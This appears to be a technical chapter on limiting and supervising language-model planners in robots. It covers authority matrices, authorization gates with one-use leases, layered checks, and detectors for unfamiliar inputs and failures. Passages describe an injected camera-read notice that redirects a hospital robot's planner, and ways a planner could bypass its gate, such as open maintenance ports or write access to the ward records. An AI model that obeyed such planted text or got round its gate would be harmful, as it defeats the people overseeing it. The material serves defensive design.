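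*Time to respond* determines whether a person's approval can work as a safeguard. Suppose a nurse needs 20 s to notice a request and 10 s to read it and decide. A robot at top speed covers 36 m in that time, so to pass through a door without stopping, it would have to ask 36 m before reaching it. The nurse may have looked at the door at the start of her decision, so her approval could rest on information that is 10 s old when the robot arrives, and the hospital allows data to be at most 5 s old. It is better for the robot to stop at the doorway and wait for approval. When it cannot wait, as when someone steps in front of it, a person cannot approve in time and the controller has to brake.

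*Strength of evidence* is how much testing supports this version of the planner taking this action under these conditions. When assessing a safeguard, Cuneo and colleagues distinguish "not yet demonstrated" from "absent", and the same distinction is useful for planners. The five-room round, for example, is not yet demonstrated.

How much autonomy a planner may have for an action depends first on how severe and reversible the possible harm is. If the harm could be serious and permanent, the planner should not go above "act with approval", however well it has done in tests. Within that limit, its level should depend on how well people can check its output and how strong the evidence is that it works. If nobody can check the output, approval is a weak safeguard, and the planner should only recommend or advise. When a person would have no time to respond, giving the machine more authority makes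 sense for emergency braking, which is simple enough to test thoroughly, but not for a planner that takes two seconds to produce an answer.

Safin and Balta describe a more general trade-off between how independently an agent runs and how much it can do. The less often people can correct its errors, the fewer consequential things it should be able to do. An agent that runs unsupervised but can only read records may be acceptable, and so may a powerful one that a person triggers at every step. Their diagram of this trade-off is qualitative, so a team can use it to compare two designs but not to determine which combinations of independence and capability are acceptable.

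### Authority that changes with the surroundings

A fixed level for each action would ignore the fact that a corridor can be quiet at ten o'clock and full of visitors at eleven. Bensalem and colleagues therefore make the autonomy envelope a function of the robot's estimated surroundings:

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H),

where ŵ is the estimated state of the world, L the level of autonomy, Π the permitted actions and tools, and H the horizon before the next checkpoint.

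The four authority levels can serve as values of L. In a bright, empty corridor, the hospital robot's envelope might be

(act; drive, wait, change route; as far as the next room).

At a patient's door it could become

(act with approval; enter, wait; one doorway).

No one has to send a new instruction for this to happen, because the change in ŵ is enough.

H matters because information becomes out of date. Suppose that open rooms close at random, after 40 minutes (2,400 s) on average. The chance that a room has closed t seconds after the planner last checked is 1 − e^(−t/2400), which is about 1% for a 25 s trip along the corridor and about 14% for the last room on a six-minute round. A checkpoint before each room keeps the chance near 1%. This can be an automatic check of the ward system, so a shorter H need not mean more work for the nurses.

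Bensalem and colleagues require the envelope to become more restrictive when conditions worsen, by lowering the level, removing actions or sending the robot to a minimal risk condition. Engineers also need a rule for restoring the planner's authority. Without one, the envelope could change several times a minute if the light hovers around 100 lux. The robot could reduce the planner's authority at once but restore it only at the next checkpoint, after a full minute of good light.

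The formula's weak point is that ŵ can be wrong. If the camera mistakes a closed door for an open one, the formula will return the wrong level without indicating any uncertainty. One precaution is to find the level for each reasonably likely state and apply the lowest. If the camera data indicate a 90% chance that the room is free and a 10% chance that a nurse is washing a patient, the robot should behave as though the patient is being washed.

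A single label cannot describe everything a planner is permitted to do. Cuneo and colleagues use an independence level only as a summary and put the actual permissions in an operating envelope. Two robots labelled "act with approval" could differ greatly if one needs approval for each doorway and the other needs it only once for a whole morning's round.

### An authority matrix for the hospital robot

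The matrix gives L for the hospital robot. Its rows are regions of the ODD, plus one row for everything outside the ODD, and its columns are types of action. As before, the hospital and its choices are invented.

| Region | Choose the order of rooms | Drive to a waypoint | Enter a patient's room | Leave supplies somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime ward, 100 lux or more, room open | Act | Act | Act with approval | Recommend |
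| Daytime ward, under 100 lux, room open | Act | Act, at 0.6 m/s or less | Recommend | Recommend |
| Room closed, or personal care under way | Act, for the other rooms | Act, to the other rooms | None | Recommend |
| Room status unknown | Act, for the other rooms | Act, to the other rooms | None | Advise |
| Inside the ODD but outside the planner's validated envelope | None; fixed program | None; fixed program | None; fixed program | None |
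| Outside the ODD | None; fallback | None; fallback | None; fallback | None |

The planner may act on its own choice of room order because a poor choice wastes only a few minutes, the robot can change it, and the hospital has tested all six orders of three rooms. Entering a patient's room is more serious and harder to undo, but a nurse can compare the proposal with the sign on the door, and the robot can wait as long as she needs. Her approval is therefore an effective safeguard, provided that she can see the door. In poor light, the camera may miss a tube or cable on the floor, so the planner may only recommend the delivery, and a porter takes the supplies in.

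The last column has a lower level because the action, though easy for the robot, could affect a patient's care. If room 2 is closed, the robot could leave its supplies at the nurses' station, but if they include a medicine that the patient needs within the hour, the patient could miss a dose. Judging that risk is a clinical matter, which the hospital has kept out of the planner's remit. When the room's status is unknown, the planner does not have enough information to propose anything and should only report what is missing.

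Each cell concerns one action, so the matrix alone would not stop a robot with approval for both entries from going straight from an isolation room to the next patient. The estimated state ŵ therefore has to include some history, such as whether anyone has cleaned the robot's wheels since it left isolation. If nobody has, every cell in the "enter" column should become "none".

### Are advising and recommending safe?

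The lower levels of the matrix rely on a person to stop bad proposals. Zheng and colleagues argue that an error by the oilfield assistant at A2 is a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch, but they give no data on how often reviewers do. They also restrict the assistant partly because nobody can verify its conclusions independently, which somewhat weakens their argument because it makes the reviewer's job harder too. Their automatic physics checks and the engineers' own expertise may make up for some of this.

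*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better on a monitoring task. Those with the aid missed events it did not report, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

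Missed events are a particular problem at the "advise" level. If the planner's display usually lists the closed rooms, a nurse may stop reading the signs on the doors and walk into room 2 on the day the planner omits it. She would then have been safer without the planner, even though it didn't propose or move anything.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. They made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced, from about 82% to 46%.

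These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, and do not show how the radiologists would have done with none. A simple calculation shows why that matters. If the advice is right a fraction a of the time, the least experienced group is correct in

0.80a + 0.20(1 − a) = 0.20 + 0.60a

of cases. Suppose they would be correct 70% of the time unaided. The advice then helps on average only if it is right more than about 83% of the time. For the most experienced group, with the same unaided rate, the threshold is about 67%. Good advice can therefore improve the average result while making people worse at noticing the errors that remain.

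A sign on a door is much easier to read than a mammogram, so nurses would probably catch more errors than the radiologists did. Still, the size of the effect on the radiologists is a reason not to assume a high catch rate. In the earlier calculation, the nurse caught four wrong proposals in five. With no other check, a planner that is wrong once in 100 proposals would then cause a wrong entry once in 500. If she caught only one in five, as the least experienced radiologists did, there would be a wrong entry once in 125 proposals, which is hardly better than the once in 100 without a nurse.

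Repetition could make this worse. A nurse who handles twelve approvals a day would see a wrong one about every eight days, after roughly a hundred correct ones. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and whether an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They leave both questions open.

The hospital can at least avoid asking when the answer doesn't matter, which is another reason to let the planner choose the order of rooms by itself. At the doorway, the robot could ask the nurse what the sign says before it shows her its proposal. This takes a few more seconds but makes her look at the door. The hospital would still need to measure how many wrong proposals she catches, because over time she may start to answer out of habit without really checking.

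### Perseverance: a recommended route with checks

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m on 10 December along routes on Mars planned by a generative model. This is the most prominent case of a machine carrying out a language-model planner's recommendations after people had checked them. NASA JPL, which led the work, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that the model analysed orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

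The laboratory's engineers ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. NASA JPL says this was to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. It also says the route was created without input from human route planners, which could suggest that nobody altered it.

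Other accounts do describe changes. Anthropic, which supplied the model, reports in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that the engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that the model had not seen gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and they divided the route more finely there. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* also mentions "a few manual tweaks" after the simulation. The best reading is that the model drafted the route by itself and people then tested, edited and sent it. In the terms used for the hospital robot, this is closest to "recommend".

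The five criteria explain why this arrangement suited Mars. A mistake can be severe and permanent, as in 2009, when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. A signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, so nobody on Earth can stop a drive that is going wrong. But the delay does not limit the time for checking a plan beforehand, and rocks and ripples do not move around like beds and visitors. The engineers could therefore examine the whole plan before the rover moved, and the rover's own navigation system could steer around obstacles between waypoints.

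The reviewers also had independent information. The one change that Anthropic describes in detail came from pictures the model had never received. A reviewer with only the orbital images would have been checking the plan against information the model had already used, like the nurse who checks the planner against the ward system it had already read.

The two drives, totalling 456 m, were only a demonstration, and the accounts do not compare their routes with ones that human planners drew for the same ground. Anthropic reports the engineers' forecast that the method will halve planning time, but the company has an interest in the result. The reviewers were also experts examining the first routes of their kind, so they had strong reason to look closely. The demonstration could not test whether they would notice the same ripples on the two-hundredth drive, after months of good routes.

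## Enforcing and withdrawing permission outside the planner

The authority matrix has no effect until something makes the robot follow it. The simplest method would be to have the planner check each action against the matrix before sending it to the controller, but the same mistake can lead the planner both to choose an action and to approve it. For example, if the planner mistakes a closed door for an open one, it looks up the rule for open rooms, finds that entering complies, and sends the robot in.

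### Why the planner cannot judge its own permission

A planner cannot independently check its own plan. It may catch a slip, such as listing a room twice, but it will tend to repeat any error in its model of the ward.

Barak Or's review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) argues that a model's confidence in an action is not permission to carry it out. The review surveys research on runtime action authorisation, which is the decision whether a model's proposed action may become physical motion. The planner may be 99% sure that room 2 is open, and may be right, but the hospital should decide whether a robot may enter an open room during lunch.

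The review defines a *silent failure* as authorising an action that the true state of the world does not allow, or that the evidence does not support, while the system appears to work normally. Authorising an action that turns out harmless by luck can therefore still count as a failure.

Language models may also treat information as an instruction. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera picks up a printed notice saying that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, malicious or out of date. The planner treats it as a new order and plans a route to Station 103 that avoids collisions and speeding. A gate that checked only for physical danger could accept this plan, although nobody authorised it.

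Their gate compares every action with a signed copy of the order. It also labels each value with its source and limits which sources may change which parts of the order. Only an operator or supervisor may set the destination, and trusted sensors may update the robot's position. Text from the camera can influence what the planner proposes, but it cannot change where the medicine goes. This makes the robot less flexible, which seems reasonable for a medicine delivery. If Station 101 really is closed, for example, the robot has to ask someone even though the planner interpreted the notice correctly.

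In preliminary tests with two language models, the planners departed from their orders in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The tests did not include a robot or a physical simulator, and the orders were assumed to be correct. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a signature shows who approved an order and that nobody has altered it, but not that the order is safe or well written. If a nurse ticks room 12 instead of room 2, the gate will enforce a delivery to room 12.

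### One action through the gate

The figures for the hospital robot are again invented. At ten in the morning, a nurse confirms an order for rooms 1, 2 and 3, and the planner proposes that the robot next drive to the door of room 2 at 1.2 m/s.

The gate first checks intent and policy. It confirms that room 2 is on the order, that the person who placed the order was authorized to, and that no hospital rule forbids the trip. These checks don't require knowledge of the corridor. If the planner had proposed room 4, the gate would have rejected the action at this step.

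Next, the gate runs the ODD check, which needs current values for the conditions in the ODD table, such as the light level, the cleaning log and the status of the room. The gate also checks the planner's limits, including its software version and the age of its data. It then looks up the action in the authority matrix, which here allows the drive to the door without approval.

The physical check determines whether the robot can make the movement safely. A bed at a bend in the corridor blocks the view, so the laser scanner can confirm only 1.3 m of clear floor, with an uncertainty of 0.3 m. The gate should assume the worst case, which leaves

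1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 m.

The robot needs 1.08 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, as before, but only 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 m from 1.0 m/s, so only the slower speed passes. Without the allowance for uncertainty, both would have passed. The gate can lower the speed to 1.0 m/s until the scanner has a view round the bend, instead of rejecting the plan. This is a modification, one of five possible decisions that Or's review lists for a gate: authorise, modify, block, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a person.

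The review's version of the stopping-distance formula adds a fixed safety margin, 0.2 m in its example of a warehouse robot. With that margin, the hospital robot at 1.0 m/s would need exactly the 1.0 m of floor it has confirmed. A margin is useful because the braking rate is also an estimate. If damp wheels reduced that rate to 0.7 m/s², the robot would need 1.01 m to stop, slightly more than it has confirmed. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle stays still.

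Once all three checks pass, the gate issues a lease for this one movement at up to 1.0 m/s. Conditions may change after approval, so the gate checks the permission again at dispatch, when it sends the movement to the controller. The lease works only once, so if the planner resends the command an hour later, the gate rejects it even if the room is still open.

The gate keeps checking permission while the robot moves. The oversight layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* also runs during execution, and its functions include interrupting an action and starting recovery. Suppose the gate checks permission every 0.1 s and a cleaner closes the corridor. At 1.0 m/s, the robot travels at most 0.1 m before the next check and another 0.80 m while stopping. Without these checks, it could drive the rest of the 30 m corridor.

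A lease also needs an expiry time because the message revoking it may not get through. If the wireless connection fails just as the cleaner closes the corridor, a ten-second lease lets the robot travel up to 10 m before it starts to stop. A one-second lease that the gate keeps renewing reduces this to 1 m, but then every network interruption longer than a second stops the robot, even if the corridor is still open.

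### The only route to the motors

A gate can control only the commands that pass through it. If a technician leaves open a maintenance port through which the planner's computer can reach the motors, the planner can move the robot without a lease. The controller should therefore accept movement commands only from the gate. Other equipment that the planner can move, such as the hospital's automatic doors, should have the same restriction.

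The planner also must not be able to edit the information the gate relies on. With write access to the ward system, it could mark room 2 as open, request entry, and pass every check.

Commercial robots already use leases, though not always for single actions. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* documentation, an application that wants to control the company's four-legged robot, Spot, must obtain a lease, send a version of it with each command, and keep it by sending a regular signal. If the signal stops for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another application can take over. The lease determines which program may command Spot, but not whether a particular command is acceptable. A hospital that used Spot could give the lease to its own gate and make the planner send its proposals there.

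The gate may crash or lose power. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend that it *fail closed*, meaning that the machine can take no action while the gate is down, apart from a small set of emergency actions authorised in advance. For the hospital robot, these might be braking and pulling into the nearest wall bay. Without them, a robot whose gate failed in front of a fire door would have to stay there. Because these actions bypass the gate, the set should be kept short and the planner should be unable to trigger them.

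A crashed gate cannot send a stop command, so the controller has to treat a missing check-in as a refusal. Spot's software stop works this way. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, designated programs must check in regularly, and the robot turns off motor power if one misses a check-in or denies permission to operate. *E-Stop Service* adds that the motors can't be powered on until all of those programs have checked in.

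Failing closed causes little disruption in a hospital, where a gate that is out of action 0.1% of the time would delay deliveries for about 86 seconds a day. A drone could not switch off its motors for that long, so it would need a second gate or a larger set of emergency actions.

### Withdrawing permission from a loaded excavator

Stopping is harder for a machine with a heavy load. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) tested leases on a simulated 30-tonne excavator carrying 1.0 to 1.7 tonnes of soil in its bucket.

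In this design, the operator specifies where the excavator may dump soil, which movements it may use and what numerical limits apply. When the planner proposes an action, a trusted program converts it into an exact movement of the joints, and a gateway checks the permission and the mechanics. The gateway then issues a one-use lease tied to that exact movement, the operator's current permissions and the machine's position. The planner therefore cannot swap the approved dump for another, even one the operator would have allowed on its own.

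At dispatch, the gateway confirms that the lease is unused and unexpired, that the permission is still current, and that no joint has moved more than about 6 degrees since approval. Some tolerance is necessary because the joints had moved by up to 0.2 degrees before all 52 delayed dispatches in the loaded tests, and a gateway that required an exact match would have refused every one. The gateway also locks the permission records during this step, so a withdrawal cannot occur between the check and the start.

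In some test runs, the operator closed the dumping site half a second after approval, before the movement began. Simpler gates that did not check whether the permission was still in force let the machine dump the full load there. The complete system, which made this second check, held the load and dumped it after the site reopened.

The operator can also close the site after the movement has started. The gateway therefore checks every 10 ms whether the permission still holds and whether the machine is following the approved movement. If either check fails, the gateway ends the authorisation and starts a smooth stop that curls the bucket back to keep the soil in. The excavator needs a new lease before it resumes, even if the site reopens.

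The table gives the worst results across four digging conditions, with torque as a percentage of the swing motor's nominal limit. *Slewing* is the turn that carries the full bucket from the digging area to the dumping site.

| Response when the site closes | Soil in the closed site, closure during dumping | Peak torque, closure during slewing | Backward swing | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
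| Continue (check at dispatch only) | 1.23 m³ | Does not stop | Does not stop | Does not stop |
| Freeze the motion | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Smooth stop, bucket not curled | 0.51 m³ | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Smooth stop, bucket curled back | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

Supervision with the smooth stop reduced the amount of soil left in the closed site by almost three quarters. It could not prevent all of the soil from landing there because some was already in the air. When the site closed before dumping began, the system left no soil there.

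Freezing the motion kept even more soil in the bucket, but during slewing the swing motor reached its limit and the arm swung back by almost 25 degrees, which would endanger anyone standing beside it. The smooth stop avoided this but needed up to 33 degrees of further turning. An operator who withdraws permission should therefore expect the machine to keep moving for a while, and the space it moves through has to be clear too. The best stop may also differ between dumping and slewing, which the fallback policy should account for.

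In the study's adversarial tests, the complete gateway let no unauthorised action through and accepted all of the legitimate ones.

The main limitation is that all of this happened in simulation, where the excavator paused while the software computed each stop. A real excavator would have kept moving during that computation, which took a median of 142 ms. The 10 ms interval therefore limits how long the gateway takes to detect a withdrawal, but not how long it takes to respond. The hospital robot, moving at 1.0 m/s, would travel 14 cm in 142 ms. The loaded tests also used scripted proposals instead of a language model, so they test the gateway but not the planner.

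### What each layer can know, and when

The checks on the hospital robot happen at different times because the information for them arrives at different times. Bensalem and colleagues build their three-layer architecture on this observation:

- The *user layer* works before the system has observed the surroundings. It knows the request, the policies and the role of the person asking.
- The *operational layer* works after the sensors have produced an estimate of the surroundings but before the machine moves. It decides whether the machine is inside its ODD and sets the planner's autonomy envelope.
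- The *functional layer* works while the machine moves. It also knows the actual path and the control commands, so it can respond to a person who steps into the corridor.

Each layer gives the next a guarantee to rely on. For example, the user layer guarantees that the plan visits only authorised rooms, so the operational layer can focus on checking whether those rooms are accessible. Information also travels back up. In the care-home example of Bensalem and colleagues, someone has moved furniture in room 18 and blocked the delivery point. The functional layer cannot steer around the obstacle, so it reports it to the layers above, and the system can revise the plan.

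Each layer can also set numerical limits and forbidden zones. When the layers differ, the merging rule mentioned earlier applies the lowest limit and the union of all the zones. Suppose the user layer limits the hospital robot to 1.0 m/s near patients, the operational layer limits it to 0.6 m/s in poor light, and the functional layer would allow 1.1 m/s in the space available. The robot may drive at 0.6 m/s. Averaging the three limits would give 0.9 m/s, which breaks the limit set for poor light. Likewise, a corridor that one layer forbids because it is wet stays forbidden even if the nurse's order permits the robot to use it.

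This rule suits speed and force, where a lower number is safer, but not the distance to keep from people, where the largest value should apply. It can also leave the robot with no permitted action, for example if one layer forbids the main corridor and another forbids the detour. Bensalem and colleagues accept that a very cautious layer could block every action, and they do not settle how to balance safety and usefulness.

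### How safe the layers are together

Bensalem and colleagues treat the system as safe when all three layers keep their guarantees. Suppose the hospital robot's layers do so in 99%, 98% and 99.5% of rounds. The probability that all three hold in the same round is then at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 = 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.995 − 2 = 0.965.

The layers fail in 1%, 2% and 0.5% of rounds. If these failures never coincide, they affect 3.5% of rounds in total. Any overlap lowers the total, so 3.5% is an upper bound whether or not the failures are independent. At 40 rounds a day, some guarantee fails in at most 1.4 rounds a day on average, though not every failure would hurt someone.

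The operational layer is the weakest. Even if the other two layers were perfect, the probability could not exceed 0.98, so the hospital would gain most by improving the operational layer.

The formulas are easy to calculate, but nobody has good values to put into them. Each step of a language-model agent depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods that assume independent samples do not apply directly. If several layers use the same language model, one misunderstanding can make them all fail at once. Bensalem and colleagues therefore present their formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates that anyone could use to deploy a robot today. Their example uses illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a bound of 0.77.

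One of their other formulas is not a valid lower bound, because it adds the probabilities that two layers fail together without subtracting the probability that all three do. In their example it gives 0.830, while their exact formula gives 0.826. The difference is small, but a bound that overstates safety should not go into a safety case. The simpler bound does not have this problem.

### Are three layers necessary?

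Bensalem and colleagues also claim that three separately certified stages are the minimum. They argue that the intent check must come before any action because physical actions are often irreversible, that the ODD check must wait for sensor data, and that a movement's safety depends on a path that does not exist until the machine moves. On this view, a design with fewer stages either leaves something unchecked or contains the three stages in a hidden form.

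The claim that separate layers are necessary is very hard to refute because it allows for hidden stages. If an engineer wrote a single program that checked the order, then the corridor and then the movement, Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three layers with concealed boundaries. They point out that explicit boundaries let engineers measure how often each check fails, which is a good practical reason to have them. But that makes separate layers useful for auditing and doesn't show that they are necessary.

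The case for separating the intent check from the ODD check is also weak for a machine that can stand still. Bensalem and colleagues worry that if the intent check waits for sensor data, an unauthorised plan may already have started. But the hospital robot could read its sensors with its brakes on, check the order and the corridor together, and move only if both were acceptable. Two stages of checks, one before the robot moves and one while it is moving, would then prevent the same harm. The case for a separate check during movement is much stronger, because a check made before departure cannot detect a person who steps out later.

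The excavator study suggests a different problem: permission may change after the machine has started. An intent check run only at the beginning would miss the closure of the dumping site. The functional layer could apply new restrictions from above, but Bensalem and colleagues list adapting to them in mid-movement as an open problem. For designing a gate, working out when each condition becomes known and when it can change is therefore more useful than choosing the number of layers. Room status, for example, needs checks before departure and at the door, with supervision in between.

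### Measuring the gate's mistakes

A gate can make mistakes in both directions, and it can also be right too late. Or's review proposes a separate rate for each. Suppose the hospital's planner makes 1,000 proposals, of which 40 are unacceptable. The gate intervenes in 38 of the 40, but in two of those cases the robot has already crossed the doorway. It also interrupts 48 of the 960 acceptable proposals. The results are:

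- *Unsafe-action intervention rate*: 38/40 = 95%
- *Pre-commit intervention rate*, which counts only interventions that come in time: 36/40 = 90%
- *False block rate*: 48/960 = 5%.

Reporting only the 95% figure would leave out the two late interventions. Even with a false block rate of only 5%, more than half of the gate's 86 interventions would be unnecessary, because acceptable proposals are so much more common than unacceptable ones. Staff who see this every day may start looking for ways to bypass the gate.

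Published results for gates are promising but incomplete. Or's review cites RoboGuard, a system that checks a language model's plans against safety rules for the robot's surroundings. In its developers' experiments, RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, but that figure does not show how many good plans it blocked. The review's author is the chief executive of a company, STATE16. The review does not test a gate, so its conclusion that robots need an independent authorisation layer is based on Or's interpretation of other people's work.

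The review also recommends that the gate record each decision, with the proposed action, the evidence, the limits in force, the software versions and the times. For the trip to room 2, the record would include a measured distance of 1.3 m, an uncertainty of 0.3 m, a requested speed of 1.2 m/s and a permitted speed of 1.0 m/s. If the robot later hit the bed at the bend, investigators could use these values to check whether the scanner had overestimated the distance, the brakes had been weaker than expected, or the controller had exceeded the speed in the lease.

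## Detecting that the planner has left its validated envelope

The gate needs a correct estimate of the robot's situation to apply the right row of the authority matrix. No sensor directly measures whether the present conditions resemble those in the planner's tests, so engineers have to infer this from indirect signs, which often disagree.

### Four questions that need different monitors

It is tempting to buy one "anomaly detector" and expect it to cover everything. There are really four questions here:

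- Are conditions outside the ODD?
- Is the planner's input unlike the data from its tests?
- Is the planner unsure which action is right?
- Is the robot failing to carry out the action?

Suppose a blanket trailing from a bed catches in one of the hospital robot's wheels, below the camera's view. The corridor is dry, bright and wide enough, so every ODD check passes. The camera images look like those from the tests, and the planner proposes the same waypoint in all ten runs. Only a comparison of planned and actual movement reveals the problem, because the robot has covered 2 m in 5 s instead of 6 m. (The robot's figures are invented, as before.)

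Other events trigger other monitors:

| Event | ODD check | Input score | Planner's uncertainty | Execution monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner finished mopping 15 minutes ago, and the floor looks dry | Alarm | – | – | – |
| Paper lanterns hang along the corridor for a festival | – | Alarm | – | – |
| Room 2 has two doors, and the planner's proposals split between them | – | – | Alarm | – |
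| A blanket catches in a wheel | – | – | – | Alarm |
| A new glass wall is invisible to the laser and the camera | – | – | – | – |

The glass wall that defeated the ODD table defeats the other monitors too, because none of them can detect what no sensor picks up.

### Checking the listed conditions

To check whether the robot is within its operational design domain (ODD), the monitor goes through each attribute in the ODD table, rejects any value that is too old and compares the rest with their limits and margins. It should run the same checks on the corridor ahead, because a robot that detects a wet floor under its wheels has already left its ODD.

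These checks take little computation, and the log shows which condition failed. But every row must pass, so ten rows that each wrongly refuse once in 1,000 checks can together cause a wrong refusal once in 100. The checks also miss the lanterns, because the table has no row for them.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution score measures how far an input lies from a reference collection. The simplest useful version is the *Mahalanobis distance*. Engineers convert each reference input into a list of numbers (features), then compute the mean μ of those lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. A new input x gets the score

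D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The covariance strongly affects the score. For example, crowding and noise might have a correlation of 0.9 because busy corridors are loud. A corridor two standard deviations above the mean on both features scores about 4. One that is just as crowded but two standard deviations quieter than the mean scores 80. Each feature on its own is equally unusual in both cases, but the tests hardly ever included a corridor that was both crowded and quiet.

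Most recent work applies such scores to robot arms driven by *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into short sequences of movements. A VLA therefore does the planner's job and part of the controller's, so the results may not carry over to a planner that only chooses waypoints. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the features in the VLA's last layer to compute the distance separately for each step of the planned movement, and keeps the largest value so that one unusual step is enough to raise the score.

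The hospital should compute μ and Σ from its own test records, rather than from the model's fine-tuning data as Seligmann and colleagues do, because the validated envelope depends on the conditions of the tests. If the supplier trained the planner on night images but nobody tested it at night, the distance from the training data would be small at 3 a.m. even though the planner was outside its envelope. If the planner is a commercial model accessed over the internet, the hospital probably cannot read its internal features. It would have to use a separate model to convert camera images into features, and would then be monitoring that model's features instead of the planner's.

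An unfamiliar input, such as the lanterns, is not necessarily dangerous. *SAFE* (2025) argues that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive for general-purpose robots, which meet new tasks all the time.

### Measuring the planner's uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and using low probabilities as a sign of uncertainty takes little extra computation. Another method is to run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Entropy measures how much they disagree. It is 0.47 bits if nine of ten runs choose room 2 and one chooses room 3, and 1 bit if the runs split evenly between the two rooms.

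Repeated runs take time. On the graphics card used for *SAFE*, generating ten action samples instead of one slowed two VLAs by factors of about 1.5 and 2.2. More importantly, the runs can agree on a wrong answer. If a planner mistakes a closed door for an open one in every run, it gives ten identical answers, with an entropy of zero.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Each of these scores needs a threshold. *Conformal prediction* calculates one from recorded cases and gives a limited guarantee about the error rate, whereas choosing a threshold by eye gives no idea how often it will be wrong.

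KnowNo, a method from 2023, used it to decide when a robot with a language-model planner should ask for help. Suppose the hospital's engineers collect n = 99 orders for which they know the right next action. For each one they record a score of 1 minus the probability that the planner gave to the right action, and they sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position

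k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th score is 0.80, the robot keeps every action to which the planner gives a probability of at least 0.20. On a new order, the planner might give 0.55 to room 2, 0.35 to room 12 and 0.10 to room 3. Two actions remain, so the robot asks a nurse which one she meant.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the new case and the recorded ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls among the lowest 95 at least 95% of the time. Whenever it does, the actions the robot keeps include the right one. The method is popular because it requires no other assumptions about the planner or its errors.

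Failure detectors produce a score at every moment t of a run, so they need a threshold curve. Engineers average the scores of one set of successful runs to get a mean curve μ_t. For each run in a second successful set, they record the largest amount by which its score rose above that curve, and then choose a value q from those amounts with the same formula. The monitor alarms when the score exceeds

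δ_t = μ_t + q.

A new successful run then triggers a false alarm with probability at most α. At α = 0.05 and 40 rounds a day, this means at most two false alarms a day on average. A lower α requires more data. The formula needs at least 99 successful runs for α = 0.01 and at least 999 for α = 0.001, which takes about 25 days at the same rate.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never alarmed would satisfy it. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, but this is not the probability that the alarm is real, and the two numbers can differ greatly.

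Exchangeability is also the assumption most likely to fail under the changes the hospital wants the monitor to detect. If the robot moves to a ward with different lighting and older patients, its new rounds no longer resemble the recorded ones, and the 5% limit no longer applies.

### Detecting that execution is failing

*SAFE* trains a small neural network to estimate whether a VLA's current run will fail. At each step, the network reads the features in the VLA's final layer and produces a failure score. It learns from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. The method assumes that failing runs on different tasks produce similar features, so a detector trained on some tasks could work on others.

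The experiments test this by keeping some tasks out of the training data. The table gives each method's average score on those unseen tasks in simulation. The score is the percentage chance that the method ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so random guessing would score 50.

| What the method uses | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the model's output | 54 to 62 |
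| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 62 to 71 |
| Overlap between successive plans, one sample each | 74 |
| Distance from earlier successes and failures, best version | 74 |
| *SAFE*, two versions | 77 and 78 |

The first row covers only two of the four combinations of model and benchmark, but on those two *SAFE* also scores 77 to 78. The output probabilities do little better than guessing, so the model's own confidence is a poor safeguard. *SAFE*'s lead over the better baselines is modest, and some of them beat it on individual benchmarks, but it adds less than 1 ms per step, so speed is no reason to leave it out. In tests on a real robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, one version of *SAFE* scored best and the other roughly tied with the best baseline.

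These experiments set the threshold on tasks the detector had seen but tested it on unseen tasks, so the conformal guarantee did not strictly apply. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, deliberately increased the mismatch by testing *SAFE* on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, changed lighting and different starting positions. They also tried to remedy it by adding altered runs (extra objects in view, reworded instructions) to the training and calibration data.

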